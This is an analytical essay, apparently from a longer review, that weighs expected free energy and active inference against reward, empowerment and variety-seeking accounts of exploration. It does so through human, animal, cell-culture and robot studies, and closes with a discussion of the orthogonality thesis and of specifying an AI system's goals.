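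Da Costa and colleagues question whether reward maximisation is the right account of intelligent choice, and want to settle the matter by comparing models against data. They cite evidence that people explore deliberately and keep their options open. But they note that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so most exploration fits either theory. Choices about information that people can't use, which some experiments have studied, are better evidence for distinguishing the two.

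An expected-utility theorist can also accept the behaviour by assuming that the agent values knowledge for its own sake. Utility would then depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on what happens to it. Wei notes that engineers already use rewards of this kind, for instance for robots that survey an area. With information gain in its utility function, an expected-utility agent makes the same choices as an active inference agent. It is still disputed whether every agent values information this way, and whether it always trades one nat of information for one nat of preference. Neither claim follows from the fact that good planners look for useful information.

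### Information as a cost

Ortega and Braun's 2015 commentary interprets information terms as a cost of processing, drawing on their earlier theory in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). In their theory, a perfectly rational agent finds the best action without effort, whereas a real one needs time and energy to deliberate. A real agent's choice is therefore a compromise between getting a good outcome and limiting deliberation.

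Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, spell out the usual formula. The agent starts from default probabilities p₀ for its actions and deliberates until it reaches new probabilities p, which it chooses to maximise

E_p[U] − KL(p‖p₀)/β

U is the utility of an action, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of deliberation. The agent does best by choosing each action with probability p ∝ p₀ exp(βU), where p₀ is the action's default probability. With no penalty, the agent always takes the action with the highest utility, as in ordinary expected-utility theory. With a very large penalty, it sticks to its defaults.

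For example, let two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, with even default probabilities and β = 1. Always choosing the better action would incur a penalty of 0.693 and leave a net value of 0.31. Choosing it 73% of the time incurs a penalty of only 0.11 and leaves 0.62, the highest net value the agent can reach. The agent isn't trying to learn anything when it chooses the worse action the other 27% of the time, though an observer might mistake those choices for exploration.

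The same formula can apply to perception, with beliefs in place of actions. Moving from a 50/50 belief to certainty then carries a penalty of 0.693/β. Epistemic value measures the same change in belief, but as a benefit. A penalty on processing would therefore make the useless sign less attractive.

Gottwald and Braun point out several weaknesses in this account. The cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so it can't show how to balance time, memory and power. Finding the best compromise also takes resources, possibly more than solving the original problem, which threatens an infinite regress. When the utilities are unknown, an observer needs further assumptions to infer them from behaviour, much as with prior preferences.

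The two interpretations nevertheless lead to different predictions about how often an agent reads the sign. Suppose the payoff is worth 0.5 nats and each agent chooses by a softmax with a precision of 1. The agent that minimises G reads the sign 55% of the time. An agent that only economises on choosing its action, and whose default is to choose each option equally often, reads it 38% of the time. If the sign is blank, the first agent's rate drops to 38% and the second agent's stays the same.

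## Tests on people, cells and artificial agents

People explore, and so do simulated agents that minimise expected free energy (G). This similarity is only weak evidence that people minimise G, because reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus and ordinary planning for reward also produce exploration. The most useful experiments are those where these accounts predict different behaviour.

### Predictions from simulated rats

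*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2018) simulates a rat choosing between two arms of a maze over 32 trials. The safe arm always gives a small reward. The risky arm gives a large reward or nothing, and the rat has to learn how often it gives the reward. The log-preferences are 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing. If the risky arm gives the large reward half the time, its average log-preference is 1, so the safe arm is better. If it does so three times in four, the average is 2.5 and the risky arm is better.

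The rat starts with a very weak belief that the two outcomes of the risky arm are equally likely. With the novelty term in its score, it mostly samples the risky arm for about ten trials and then settles on the better arm. Without that term, a rat that chooses with little randomness stays with the safe arm and never learns that the risky arm is better. A rat that explores only by choosing at random takes the risky arm at a roughly constant rate. The timing of choices therefore distinguishes directed curiosity from random exploration, because directed curiosity makes risky choices frequent at first and rarer as the rat learns.

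An exact calculation would not make the rat prefer the risky arm early on, because that arm starts 1 nat behind the safe one and an outcome with two possibilities can provide at most 0.693 nats of information. The exploration in these simulations seems to depend on how the program approximates novelty.

In another version, a cue shows whether the risky arm gives a reward 75% or 25% of the time. When the rate changes at random between trials, the rat visits the cue on nearly every trial, but when the rate stays the same, the visits fall off after about a third of the trials. Without the information term, the cue is no more attractive than the starting point. As in the earlier mazes, though, a planner that could respond to the cue would visit it even without that term, because choosing the better arm each time averages 2.25, compared with 2 for always choosing the safe arm.

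These results describe the model's behavior, not people's. The predicted decline in exploration could distinguish directed curiosity from random choice, but it can't show that expected free energy (G) is the cause, because any bonus that shrinks with experience predicts the same decline. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also point out that people choose rewarding options more often and so know them best, which makes it hard for experimenters to tell whether reward or uncertainty is guiding them.

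### People in bandit tasks and random regions

In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making under an active inference framework* (2025), Zhang and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while 25 people chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, a task called a two-armed bandit. An active inference model explained the choices better than reinforcement learning models did. Activity over frontal, central and parietal regions varied with the novelty of the options, and the researchers traced a signal related to expected free energy to the front of the brain.

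The model comparison is the more relevant result, but how much it supports the information term depends on which models lost. If the losing models had no exploration bonus, the result shows only that people explore in a directed way. The EEG result is compatible with many theories, since a brain that planned only for reward would also need to track its uncertainty.

A harder test is whether people lose interest in randomness once they understand it. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, had participants move between 58 images by choosing one of three disks under each. Beyond these were three goal images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. Six of the 58 images formed a path to the goals and two were traps. The other fifty contained no reward, and most moves from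 them led at random to another of the fifty.

The layout made it very likely that each person would find the same goal every time. This goal was worth 2 francs for some people, who had a reason to keep looking for a better one, and 4 francs for others, who didn't. Among the 57 people analysed, the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches didn't get shorter between the second and fifth rounds. Some of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could reconstruct the whole path to the goal, so not knowing the route doesn't explain most of the wandering.

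The researchers compared four reinforcement learning models that differed only in their internal reward:

- one rewarded images that the person had rarely visited;
- one rewarded information gain about how the images were connected;
- one rewarded surprising transitions;
- one had no internal reward.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The model with a reward for rarely visited images predicted choices best, and the one with a reward for information gain came second. The winning model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It has about 30 parameters, and they present it as a summary of the behaviour that may not match the underlying mental process. They call its reward "novelty", but it depends only on visit counts, so it isn't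 the novelty term in G.

None of the four models minimises G, and G's prediction for this task depends on what the agent seeks information about. If the agent values only information about how the images connect, it should visit the random region less as it learns. But if the next image counts as a hidden state, a random move has an epistemic value of up to ln 50 = 3.91 nats, however well the agent knows the region. That agent would keep going back, as the participants did. The experiment therefore counts against a drive to learn the structure of the environment, but a modeller could still fit the second version of G to the results after the fact.

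### Paying to know sooner

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett and colleagues (2016) offered 80 people the chance to give up money to see the outcome of a lottery early. Looking early had no effect on the outcome, so an agent that cares only about money would never pay to do it. Participants nevertheless paid considerable amounts.

These choices are weaker support for a reward for information than they appear, because the participants were going to learn the outcome anyway. For an even lottery, the total information is 0.693 nats whether it arrives early or late, so sophisticated inference gives the agent no reason to pay for an earlier look. A planner that scores fixed plans would pay, but only because of the double counting described earlier. Bennett and colleagues could explain the choices well by assuming that people dislike remaining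 uncertain. The strength of that dislike depends on how long the uncertainty lasts, whereas information gain does not depend on duration.

### Diversity and control as rivals

An agent can be driven to explore without valuing information. It might seek variety in the situations it visits, or it might seek influence. Researchers call a formal version of influence empowerment: the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and what happens next,

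empowerment(s) = max I(action; next state | s)

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions in state s. A light switch with two reliable positions has an empowerment of 0.693 nats however long someone has owned it. Its information gain is zero as soon as they know how it works.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared these drives in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. Twenty-six children aged eight or over and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes without being told a goal or shown a score. The researchers measured progress mainly by the number of achievements a player unlocked, such as making a pickaxe. For each player, they also calculated how varied the situations were (state entropy), how much information the player gained and how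 much empowerment the player experienced.

In that first version, progress correlated significantly with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. The version published in November 2026, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), reports positive correlations for all three measures in both children and adults. In children, the correlations were stronger for entropy and empowerment than for information gain. In both versions, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose throughout. The researchers suggest that explorers look for new situations first and for control later.

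The result is a fair challenge to any theory that makes information gain the main motive for exploration, but it needs careful interpretation. The information measure rewards any combination of action and situation that the player hasn't tried much, even if the action does nothing, so someone who presses every useless button in every new place scores well. The comparison also favors empowerment, because empowerment measures how reliably players can bring about changes, and the game awards achievements for meaningful changes. The correlations also don't show what players were trying to do, since a skilled player will end up with more control than a beginner even if the same curiosity motivates both.

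Lidayan and colleagues cite other studies that support different accounts of what people seek. In a 2023 study of the game Little Alchemy, people preferred actions that opened up further actions, as empowerment predicts. In some other studies, people seemed to choose experiences for their information gain, and in others they preferred tasks where they expected to improve.

### Staying by the food

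The maximum occupancy principle takes the idea of variety furthest. It holds that agents act so as to keep as many future paths open as possible and to use them. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated, the agent maximises

V = E[Σ γᵗ H(aₜ)]

where H(aₜ) is the entropy of its own choice at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. There is no reward for food and no preference for staying alive. But a dead agent has only one thing it can do, so its choices have zero entropy from then on, and an agent that maximises V will eat in order to go on having choices.

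The two agents' world is a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and an agent with no energy dies. Each source may be full or empty, and an agent can tell which only by standing on it. The active inference agent uses a form of sophisticated inference, and its preferences treat all states alike except death. Because its behaviour depends on how randomly it chooses, the researchers compared the two agents at a level of randomness where they live about equally long.

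| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

As its choices became more precise, the active inference agent settled at a single source. At the highest precision tested, it spent 99.8% of its time there and lived for about 4,900 steps, compared with about 540 steps at the lowest precision. An empowerment agent that planned five steps ahead also stayed close to one source, but the other source was too far away for it to take into account.

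In this world an information seeker should stay where it is, so the active inference agent's behaviour does not show that it lacks curiosity. A full source stays full with a probability of 80% per step, and an empty one stays empty with the same probability, so an agent standing on a source learns 0.500 nats at every step. Staying for eight steps yields 4 nats, whereas walking the eight steps to the other source yields at most 0.693 nats on arrival and nothing on the way. The version of G in this experiment also favours the sources for a reason unrelated to learning. It penalises ambiguous readings without rewarding varied ones, which gives an agent on a source an advantage of another 0.693 nats per step, even if it already knows what it will see.

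The experiment separates the two theories because one agent monitors a changing resource while the other roams. Observing an animal in a similar enclosure could show which agent it resembles more. But Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't run their active inference agent without the ambiguity term, so it isn't clear how much of its tendency to stay near the food comes from seeking information and how much from the need to eat. They expect that an active inference agent would explore widely if uncertainty were spread over many places.

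### Neurons that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan et al., 2022) reports the best-known test of the free energy principle on living cells. The researchers placed cultures of human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle.

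After a hit, the electrodes gave the cultures a brief, regular pattern of stimulation, and after a miss they gave several seconds of random stimulation. The cultures received no food or drug as a reward. The researchers reasoned that if cells act to make their input predictable, they should come to hit the ball. Within five minutes of play, the cultures' rallies grew longer, a sign of learning that did not appear in the control conditions. Further experiments indicated that the learning depended on structured feedback about the result of each move.

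The experiment tests whether neurons change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. The older form of surprise minimisation, which has no reward for information, predicts that they will. The game doesn't let a culture choose between a more and a less informative option. An agent that sought information would also gain nothing from the random stimulation, which reveals nothing about the ball, so the results fit an information seeker and a pure surprise avoider equally well. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which random stimulation disrupts the preceding pattern of activity and regular stimulation leaves it in place.

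A similar set-up could test for information-seeking. Suppose a culture can trigger either of two patterns of stimulation, which are equally regular and occur equally often, but only one indicates where the next ball will appear. If the culture came to favour the informative pattern even though its choice didn't affect its later performance, surprise avoidance wouldn't explain the preference.

### Switching curiosity off in a robot

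Researchers can remove the information term from an artificial agent and leave the rest unchanged, which they can't do with people. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, did this with a simulated robot that had two wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. It learned to obey commands such as "push red cube". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

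The robot's score combined a reward for carrying out the command, a reward for varied movements and a curiosity term, which measured how far each new observation changed the robot's beliefs about hidden states. This term measures information the robot has just gained rather than information it expects to gain, but the robot learns from experience which actions tend to yield information.

| | Training epochs | Success on untrained commands |
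|---|---|---|
| With curiosity about all senses | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| Without curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

The 60,000-epoch figures come from ten robots with different random starting points. The comparison is good evidence that the curiosity term speeds up learning. But the term isn't necessary, at least for this task, because robots without it nearly caught up when they trained for twice as long. Tinker and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

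Part of the benefit may come from a tutor's voice, which told the robot which goal it had achieved whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one. Curiosity about that voice rewards the robot for doing the named things it will later have to do on command. Robots that were curious about their other senses but not about the voice did less well. The experiment doesn't include a robot with a different kind of bonus, such as one for rarely visited situations, so it supports curiosity in general more than the particular term in G.

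Strong overall performance is even less informative. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent that learned ten simple video games within 10,000 steps each and outperformed established deep reinforcement learning systems over that short period. Its planning can include a reward for information, but it also has built-in assumptions that scenes consist of objects, that objects move along smooth paths and that they affect one another when they meet. An agent with these assumptions should learn such games quickly with or without that reward, so AXIOM's lead doesn't show what the reward contributes.

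### Curiosity about what a model has forgotten

An information term can only respond to uncertainty that the agent's model represents. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a case in which this limitation causes a problem. Their agent drives a simulated car and plans by imagining up to 15 steps ahead. It uses a common stand-in for epistemic value, the disagreement between five predictors of the next state. The predictors are meant to disagree wherever the agent still has something to learn.

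The researchers trained a detector to read from the agent's internal state whether there was an obstacle on the road. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.85 on states based on the latest camera input. On imagined states it scored 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after fifteen, so information about the obstacle was gradually lost as the agent imagined further ahead. Disagreement between the five predictors scored only 0.52 at telling roads with obstacles from clear ones, because all five lost this information in the same way and their predictions stayed similar.

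The car avoided all 28 obstacles when it had their coordinates and some purpose-built steering rules, but none without direct information about where they were.

Kwon and colleagues describe this as a case study of a single trained model. The detector was trained on camera-based states, so some of its decline on imagined ones may reflect unfamiliarity rather than lost information. Disagreement between predictors only approximates epistemic value, but an exact calculation would have a similar limitation, because it measures what the agent could learn according to its own model. If the model predicts with high confidence that the road ahead is clear, checking the road has no epistemic value, so an agent can minimise G correctly without seeking the information it most needs.

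### What would tell the accounts apart

Exploration that fades with experience doesn't favour G over its rivals, and neither does checking a cue before a choice that depends on it.

The theories make different predictions when information, control and variety are available separately. Suppose a person can go to one of three panels. The person already knows how each one works, and none of them affects any later payoff.

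| Panel | Information gain | Empowerment | Entropy of available choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each turning a lamp its own colour | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Four buttons that all turn the lamp red | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| One button that shows how a stranger's coin landed | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimises G should choose the coin if it has no preference among the things it might see. An empowerment agent should choose the first panel. An agent that maximises the variety of its own actions should be indifferent between the first two, and one that cares only about payoffs has no reason to prefer any of them.

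The proviso about preferences matters because a defender of G could explain any choice here by a liking for coloured lamps or a dislike of coins. A scrambled version of the coin panel controls for this. The person knows that it shows heads and tails at random, equally often. Any liking for the display itself applies to both versions, so a consistent preference for the accurate one would be evidence that the person values the information. The result of the stranger's coin toss, unlike the outcome of the lottery, must stay unknown to anyone who doesn't look.

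Even that wouldn't separate G from an ordinary taste for knowledge. G always weights one nat of information equally with one nat of preference. Testing this takes two prices, because the modeller can choose the preference scale to fit one. A display that identifies one of eight equally likely symbols conveys 2.079 nats, exactly three times as much as the coin. If the first price fixes the preference scale, and preferences rise in proportion to money over such small sums, G predicts that the person will pay three times as much to see the display as to see the coin.

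## Law or description, and what either implies for an agent's goals

If people refused to pay three times as much for the eight-symbol display as for the coin, that would be evidence against the claim that they minimise expected free energy (G), but not against the free energy principle. In *Of woodlice and men* (2018), an interview with Martin Fortier and Daniel Friedman, Friston compared the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive how mechanical systems move, and said that it "cannot be falsified". In his view, one can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it.

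A principle that no observation could contradict may still be useful, but it may imply little about what an intelligent agent will want. How much it implies depends on what kind of claim it is, and its supporters and critics disagree about that.

### A principle, a modelling language or a mechanism

Friston separates the free energy principle from process theories such as predictive coding, which are hypotheses about how a system conforms to it. Predictive coding implies, for example, that no principal cell (the kind of neuron thought to encode expectations and errors) sends signals both up and down the cortical hierarchy. If anatomists found many cells that did, it would be evidence against predictive coding but not against the principle, because another process theory could replace predictive coding.

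In the interview, Friston recalls watching woodlice as a boy. They were scurrying about in the sun, apparently looking for shade. He realised that they were moving faster in the sun and slower in the shade, which is enough to make them collect in the shade. An observer could describe the woodlice as preferring shade, although none of them has to want it or find out where it is. Friston says the free energy principle explains things in exactly this way. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he points out that the principle's founding papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to".

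Some philosophers defend the principle as an analysis of what it means for a self-organizing system to exist. On this view, the reasons to believe the principle are mathematical and conceptual, and its role is to regulate process theories. A process theory that conforms to the principle describes a system that can correct its own errors without being given the right answers.

*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) argues that it is a mistake even to ask whether the free energy principle is true. Andrews separates a model's mathematical structure from its construal, which is the interpretation of its symbols. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote a pair of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. Without a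 construal, the equations are not about chemicals or fish. On this view, the free energy principle is also a structure without a construal, so it has no empirical content to test.

Andrews supports this by listing the models researchers have built on the principle. They include materialist and dualist models of the mind, and models with and without mental representations. A theory that implied all of these would contradict itself, but a piece of mathematics implies none of them. Each model therefore needs its own evidence, and a successful model of eye movements, for instance, doesn't make a claim about cells more credible.

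Other critics want the principle to describe real mechanisms. Andrews reports that Colombo and Wright considered in 2018 whether it might be only a modeller's tool, but then assumed that its probabilities are more than that. Andrews finds this assumption unjustified, but Friston has encouraged it. In the same interview, he said that the principle, predictive coding and the Bayesian brain hypothesis accurately describe how the brain works, from the problem it solves down to its biology. Critics who ask for evidence about mechanisms are responding to such claims.

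Supporters have also objected to defending the principle as mathematics alone. *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* argues that mismatches between the principle and real systems are a poor reason to treat it as a mere instrument. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue that it is itself a fallacy to accuse the theory of mistaking its map for the territory. A realist still has to show which systems meet the principle's conditions, and the studies of Markov blankets described earlier suggest this is difficult.

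### Whether the description is useful

People can find a modelling language unhelpful even though it can't be refuted. Steven Byrnes (2023) makes this complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, writing from the standpoint of AI safety research. Byrnes accepts that mathematical truths can be valuable. Physicists who tried to do without Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries, would keep rediscovering it. But Byrnes has found no claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it.

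Byrnes's test case is a thermostat. One can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes then supposes that its spring sticks, or that two thermostats control one heater and both must agree before it comes on. He bets that people who think of the thermostat as a feedback device will easily work out what happens, and that people who think in terms of predictions will struggle. The bet is not experimental evidence, but how easily people can reason with a modelling language is a fair way to judge it.

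The example also separates two senses of "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, whereas the thermostat only reacts. The difference matters for curiosity because only a system that represents several possibilities can work out how much an observation would reduce its uncertainty about them. The computer could estimate the value of another weather station, but the thermostat has no means of doing so.

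*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) argues that ordinary control theory suits machines that engineers design, but not brains or trained neural networks, whose workings nobody specified. It adds that a general framework can at least supply shared definitions of goals, beliefs and agency. Jeff Beck defended the framework similarly in the comments on Byrnes's post. He noted that mathematicians thought it obvious that any property defines a set until they tried to formalise the idea and found contradictions. He thinks talk of matter having beliefs might hide similar problems that only a precise definition would expose.

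In the same discussion, Byrnes argues from the case of a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It has no machinery for learning, because there is nothing to learn. The principle applies to it as it does to any organism, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn about their surroundings, and therefore can't imply a universal drive to learn.

A defender replied that the free energy principle implies that even rocks "learn", since a rock's temperature is an inference about the temperature around it. That keeps the claim universal, but a rock does nothing to find out how warm the air is. *A reply to Byrnes* concedes more by treating active inference as a theory of agency that was inspired by the principle but doesn't follow from it. On this view, the principle need not explain where preferences come from.

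### Optimal for some beliefs and some losses

The principle's generality largely resembles that of the complete class theorem, a statistical result Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Andrews cites the theorem as the reason one can treat so many systems as if they had a model of their surroundings.

The complete class theorem is about decision rules, which specify an action for each possible observation. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state of the world. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent may choose between rules at random, then every undominated rule has the lowest average loss under some prior over the states.

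A person hears a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet counts as a loss of 1, and so does carrying the umbrella on a dry day.

| Rule | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry | Best when the prior probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | 0 | 1 | at least 80% |
| Never carry it | 1 | 0 | at most 20% |
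| Follow the forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | between 20% and 80% |
| Do the opposite | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

A graph shows why the theorem holds. Each rule is a point, with its loss in rain on one axis and its loss in dry weather on the other. Choosing at random between two rules can reach any point on the line between them, so the achievable points fill a region without dents. An undominated rule lies on the lower left edge of that region, where a straight line can touch it without cutting into the region. The line's slope gives the relative weights of rain and dry weather in the prior.

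If the loss function is fixed, doing the opposite of the forecast is not optimal under any prior, so the theorem excludes that rule. But for someone who enjoys getting wet and likes carrying umbrellas in the sun, the losses are reversed and the same rule has an expected loss of only 0.2. If an observer can choose both the loss function and the prior, any rule can be made optimal. In the trivial case, every outcome has the same loss and every rule is optimal.

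Behaviour also doesn't reveal which pair of beliefs and preferences is correct. A person who always carries an umbrella may think that rain is 90% likely. Another may think it only 10% likely but consider getting wet 40 times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Both have reason to take the umbrella even after a dry forecast, and both ignore the forecast. An agent can therefore be perfectly Bayesian and make no use of available information, let alone look for more.

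The universality that Da Costa and colleagues claim for active inference is just as permissive about an agent's goals. A robot that meets the assumptions of the derivation for precise agents behaves exactly like some active inference agent, whether it is rewarded for cleaning floors or for spreading dirt.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Intelligence here roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

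Read as a description, the free energy principle is compatible with the thesis, because it fits the cleaning robot and the dirt-spreading robot equally well. But this compatibility isn't evidence for the thesis, because being able to write down a goal doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent could have it. Treating the principle as a modelling language leads to the same conclusion, since the modeller supplies the preferences.

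If minimising G is the mechanism behind all intelligent choice, then every intelligent agent would value information for its own sake, and an agent that cared only about clean floors would be impossible. This would be an exception to the thesis, and its size would depend on how far valuing information can pull an agent away from its other goals.

With λ again setting the strength of the agent's preferences, comparing plans a and b gives

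G(b) − G(a) = λ[U(a) − U(b)] + I(a) − I(b)

where U is a plan's expected utility and I is its epistemic value. Information gain can't be negative, and it can't exceed the agent's uncertainty. With N possible hidden states, the uncertainty is at most ln N. So if plan a beats every other plan by at least δ in expected utility, the agent will rank it first whenever

λδ > ln N

λ has no upper limit, so every finite model allows preferences strong enough to keep curiosity from changing the ranking. For plans with many steps, N must count whole sequences of hidden states.

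Suppose a robot can either finish a job, which has utility 1, or look up the answer to a question with 1,000 equally likely answers. The answer has no practical use, so looking it up has utility 0, but it provides 6.91 nats of information. If the robot chooses by a softmax with a precision of 1, and λ is the weight on utility, it looks up the answer with probability 1,000/(1,000 + exp(λ)).

| Preference strength λ | Probability of looking up the answer |
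|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 0.0002% |

At a strength of 20, the robot is in practice as single-minded as one with no curiosity. It would pursue its job just as single-mindedly if that job were cleaning the floor, spreading dirt or something much worse. If it can plan to respond to what it learns, it will still look for information that helps with the job. Bostrom similarly argued in the same paper that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as improving their knowledge.

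### An agent with no preferences

At the opposite extreme, λ is zero and all outcomes are equally preferred. If the preferences concern observations, pragmatic value is the same for every plan and only epistemic value remains. Such an agent is purely curious, and it can still cause harm. Suppose a laboratory robot knows that one of eight flasks will explode when heated, and thinks each equally likely. Reading a written record would narrow the candidates to four, a gain of 0.693 nats. Heating all eight would identify the flask, a gain of 2.08 nats. A robot with flat preferences heats them all, because doing so yields more information and it has no preference for avoiding an explosion.

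Flat preferences over hidden states can even make an agent destroy information it already has. Suppose an agent can shake a sealed box containing a coin but never open it, and knows that the coin now shows heads. If it leaves the box alone, its forecast puts all the probability on heads, which is 0.693 nats away from a flat distribution. If it shakes the box, its forecast becomes even and the distance falls to zero. The agent sees the same closed box either way, so ambiguity is the same for both actions. It therefore shakes the box, even though the standard theory describes G as a reason to seek information.

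Whether an agent stays curious once its goals are removed depends on where the modeller wrote those goals and how the modeller divided up the outcomes. For example, a flat distribution over "fed", "hungry" and "starving" gives being fed a probability of one third, while a flat distribution over "fed" and "not fed" gives it one half.

### The case for a universal drive

A defender of universal curiosity can point out that strong preferences outweigh the information term without removing it. For any finite λ, the robot would still leave its job to pursue a question with enough possible answers, and it would still choose the more informative of two actions that were otherwise equally good. Curiosity might be present even in agents that rarely show it, just as gravity acts on a cup held up by a table.

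This position is coherent and has testable consequences. In the earlier example of the useless sign, a modeller could cancel the information gain by making each reading of the sign less preferred. But this works only for the first look. A second look provides no new information and the penalty remains, so the agent should now avoid looking again. An agent with the information term changes its choices as its uncertainty changes, even when the possible outcomes stay the same, and a fixed value for each reading can't reproduce that pattern.

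The argument still assumes that the agent minimises G, which the derivations did not establish for every persisting system. It also assumes that the agent's actions differ in how much information they reveal. And an agent that would set aside its goals only to answer a question with billions of possible answers might never encounter such a question.

Goals may also be less separate from intelligence than the orthogonality thesis suggests. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent's preferences can depend on data, as they did for the simulated agent that learned to seek out obstacles.

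This makes it risky to assume that an agent's goals will stay fixed as it becomes more capable, but it doesn't show that capable agents will arrive at similar goals. Suppose two identical agents learn preferences by counting, each starting with one count for red and one for blue. If one observes red 30 times and blue 10 times, and the other observes the reverse, the first will give red a preferred probability of 74% and the second will give it 26%. They learn equally well but prefer opposite colors, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

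### Writing goals into an AI system

Some researchers see active inference as a route to safer AI because users can write an agent's goals into an identifiable place, its world model. Da Costa and colleagues call it "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Any difference in behaviour between two agents comes from a difference between their models. This is useful for a small model with labelled states, because an engineer can read the preferences directly. It is less useful when a neural network learns the states for itself, because the preference may be explicit while the meaning of the state it refers to remains obscure.

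Da Costa and colleagues also expect agents that minimise G to be cautious, avoiding the chance of a large loss even when a gamble is fair on average. This would matter in surgery, for example. Their formula doesn't guarantee such caution. Suppose log-preferences are proportional to money, and an agent can accept or refuse a coin toss for $1,000. Both choices have the same average log-preference, but the risk term also rewards an unpredictable outcome, so accepting scores 0.693 nats better and the agent gambles.

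The agent becomes cautious only if the modeller weights the loss more heavily than the gain. At one unit per dollar, the loss has to score below about −1,001.4. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that a designer could also make a reward-maximising agent cautious by adjusting its rewards, but object that there is no definite answer to whether a loss should score −1,001 or −1,005. The same objection applies to choosing an active inference agent's preferences.

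Beck suggested starting from human behaviour instead. Designers would record the actions people take in some area of work and the outcomes, then train an agent to reproduce both in the same proportions. They would then train another agent to produce somewhat better outcomes while keeping the proportions of actions the same. This is meant to rule out drastic measures, such as ending world hunger by killing everyone. Beck acknowledged that some outcomes may be unreachable this way and suggested moving towards them in small steps.

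Byrnes likes the general aim of AI that acts in human-like ways, but doubts that such records could capture enough. Much of what people do, such as thinking through a problem, leaves no visible action to copy, and innovation means doing things that aren't in the record. Matching proportions is also a loose constraint. If surgeons operate on a tenth of their patients, an agent could match that rate by operating on a different tenth. The mistake would have to show up in the outcomes, and some harms take years to appear.

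Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose that an AI system should infer other agents' world models, which contain their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. They contrast this with approaches that mainly put safeguards around behaviour. For example, they sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, in which agents act cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others. The paper is a research roadmap and describes choosing the right kind of generative model as an open problem. It cites AXIOM's quick learning of video games as a sign that parts of the plan are practical. AXIOM's performance supports the idea that agents can learn how objects behave, which is easier to check than whether they have understood what people want.

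An assistant that sees only the habits of the two umbrella carriers can't tell which one expects rain and which one dreads it. If it learns that the day will certainly be dry, it should tell the first to leave the umbrella at home, and it has to know that the second would welcome the same news for a different reason. If the chance of rain is 10%, only the one who dreads it would still want the umbrella. Watching how each responds to reliable forecasts would help to separate beliefs from preferences, but an assistant has to make such inferences about many other kinds of behavior too.

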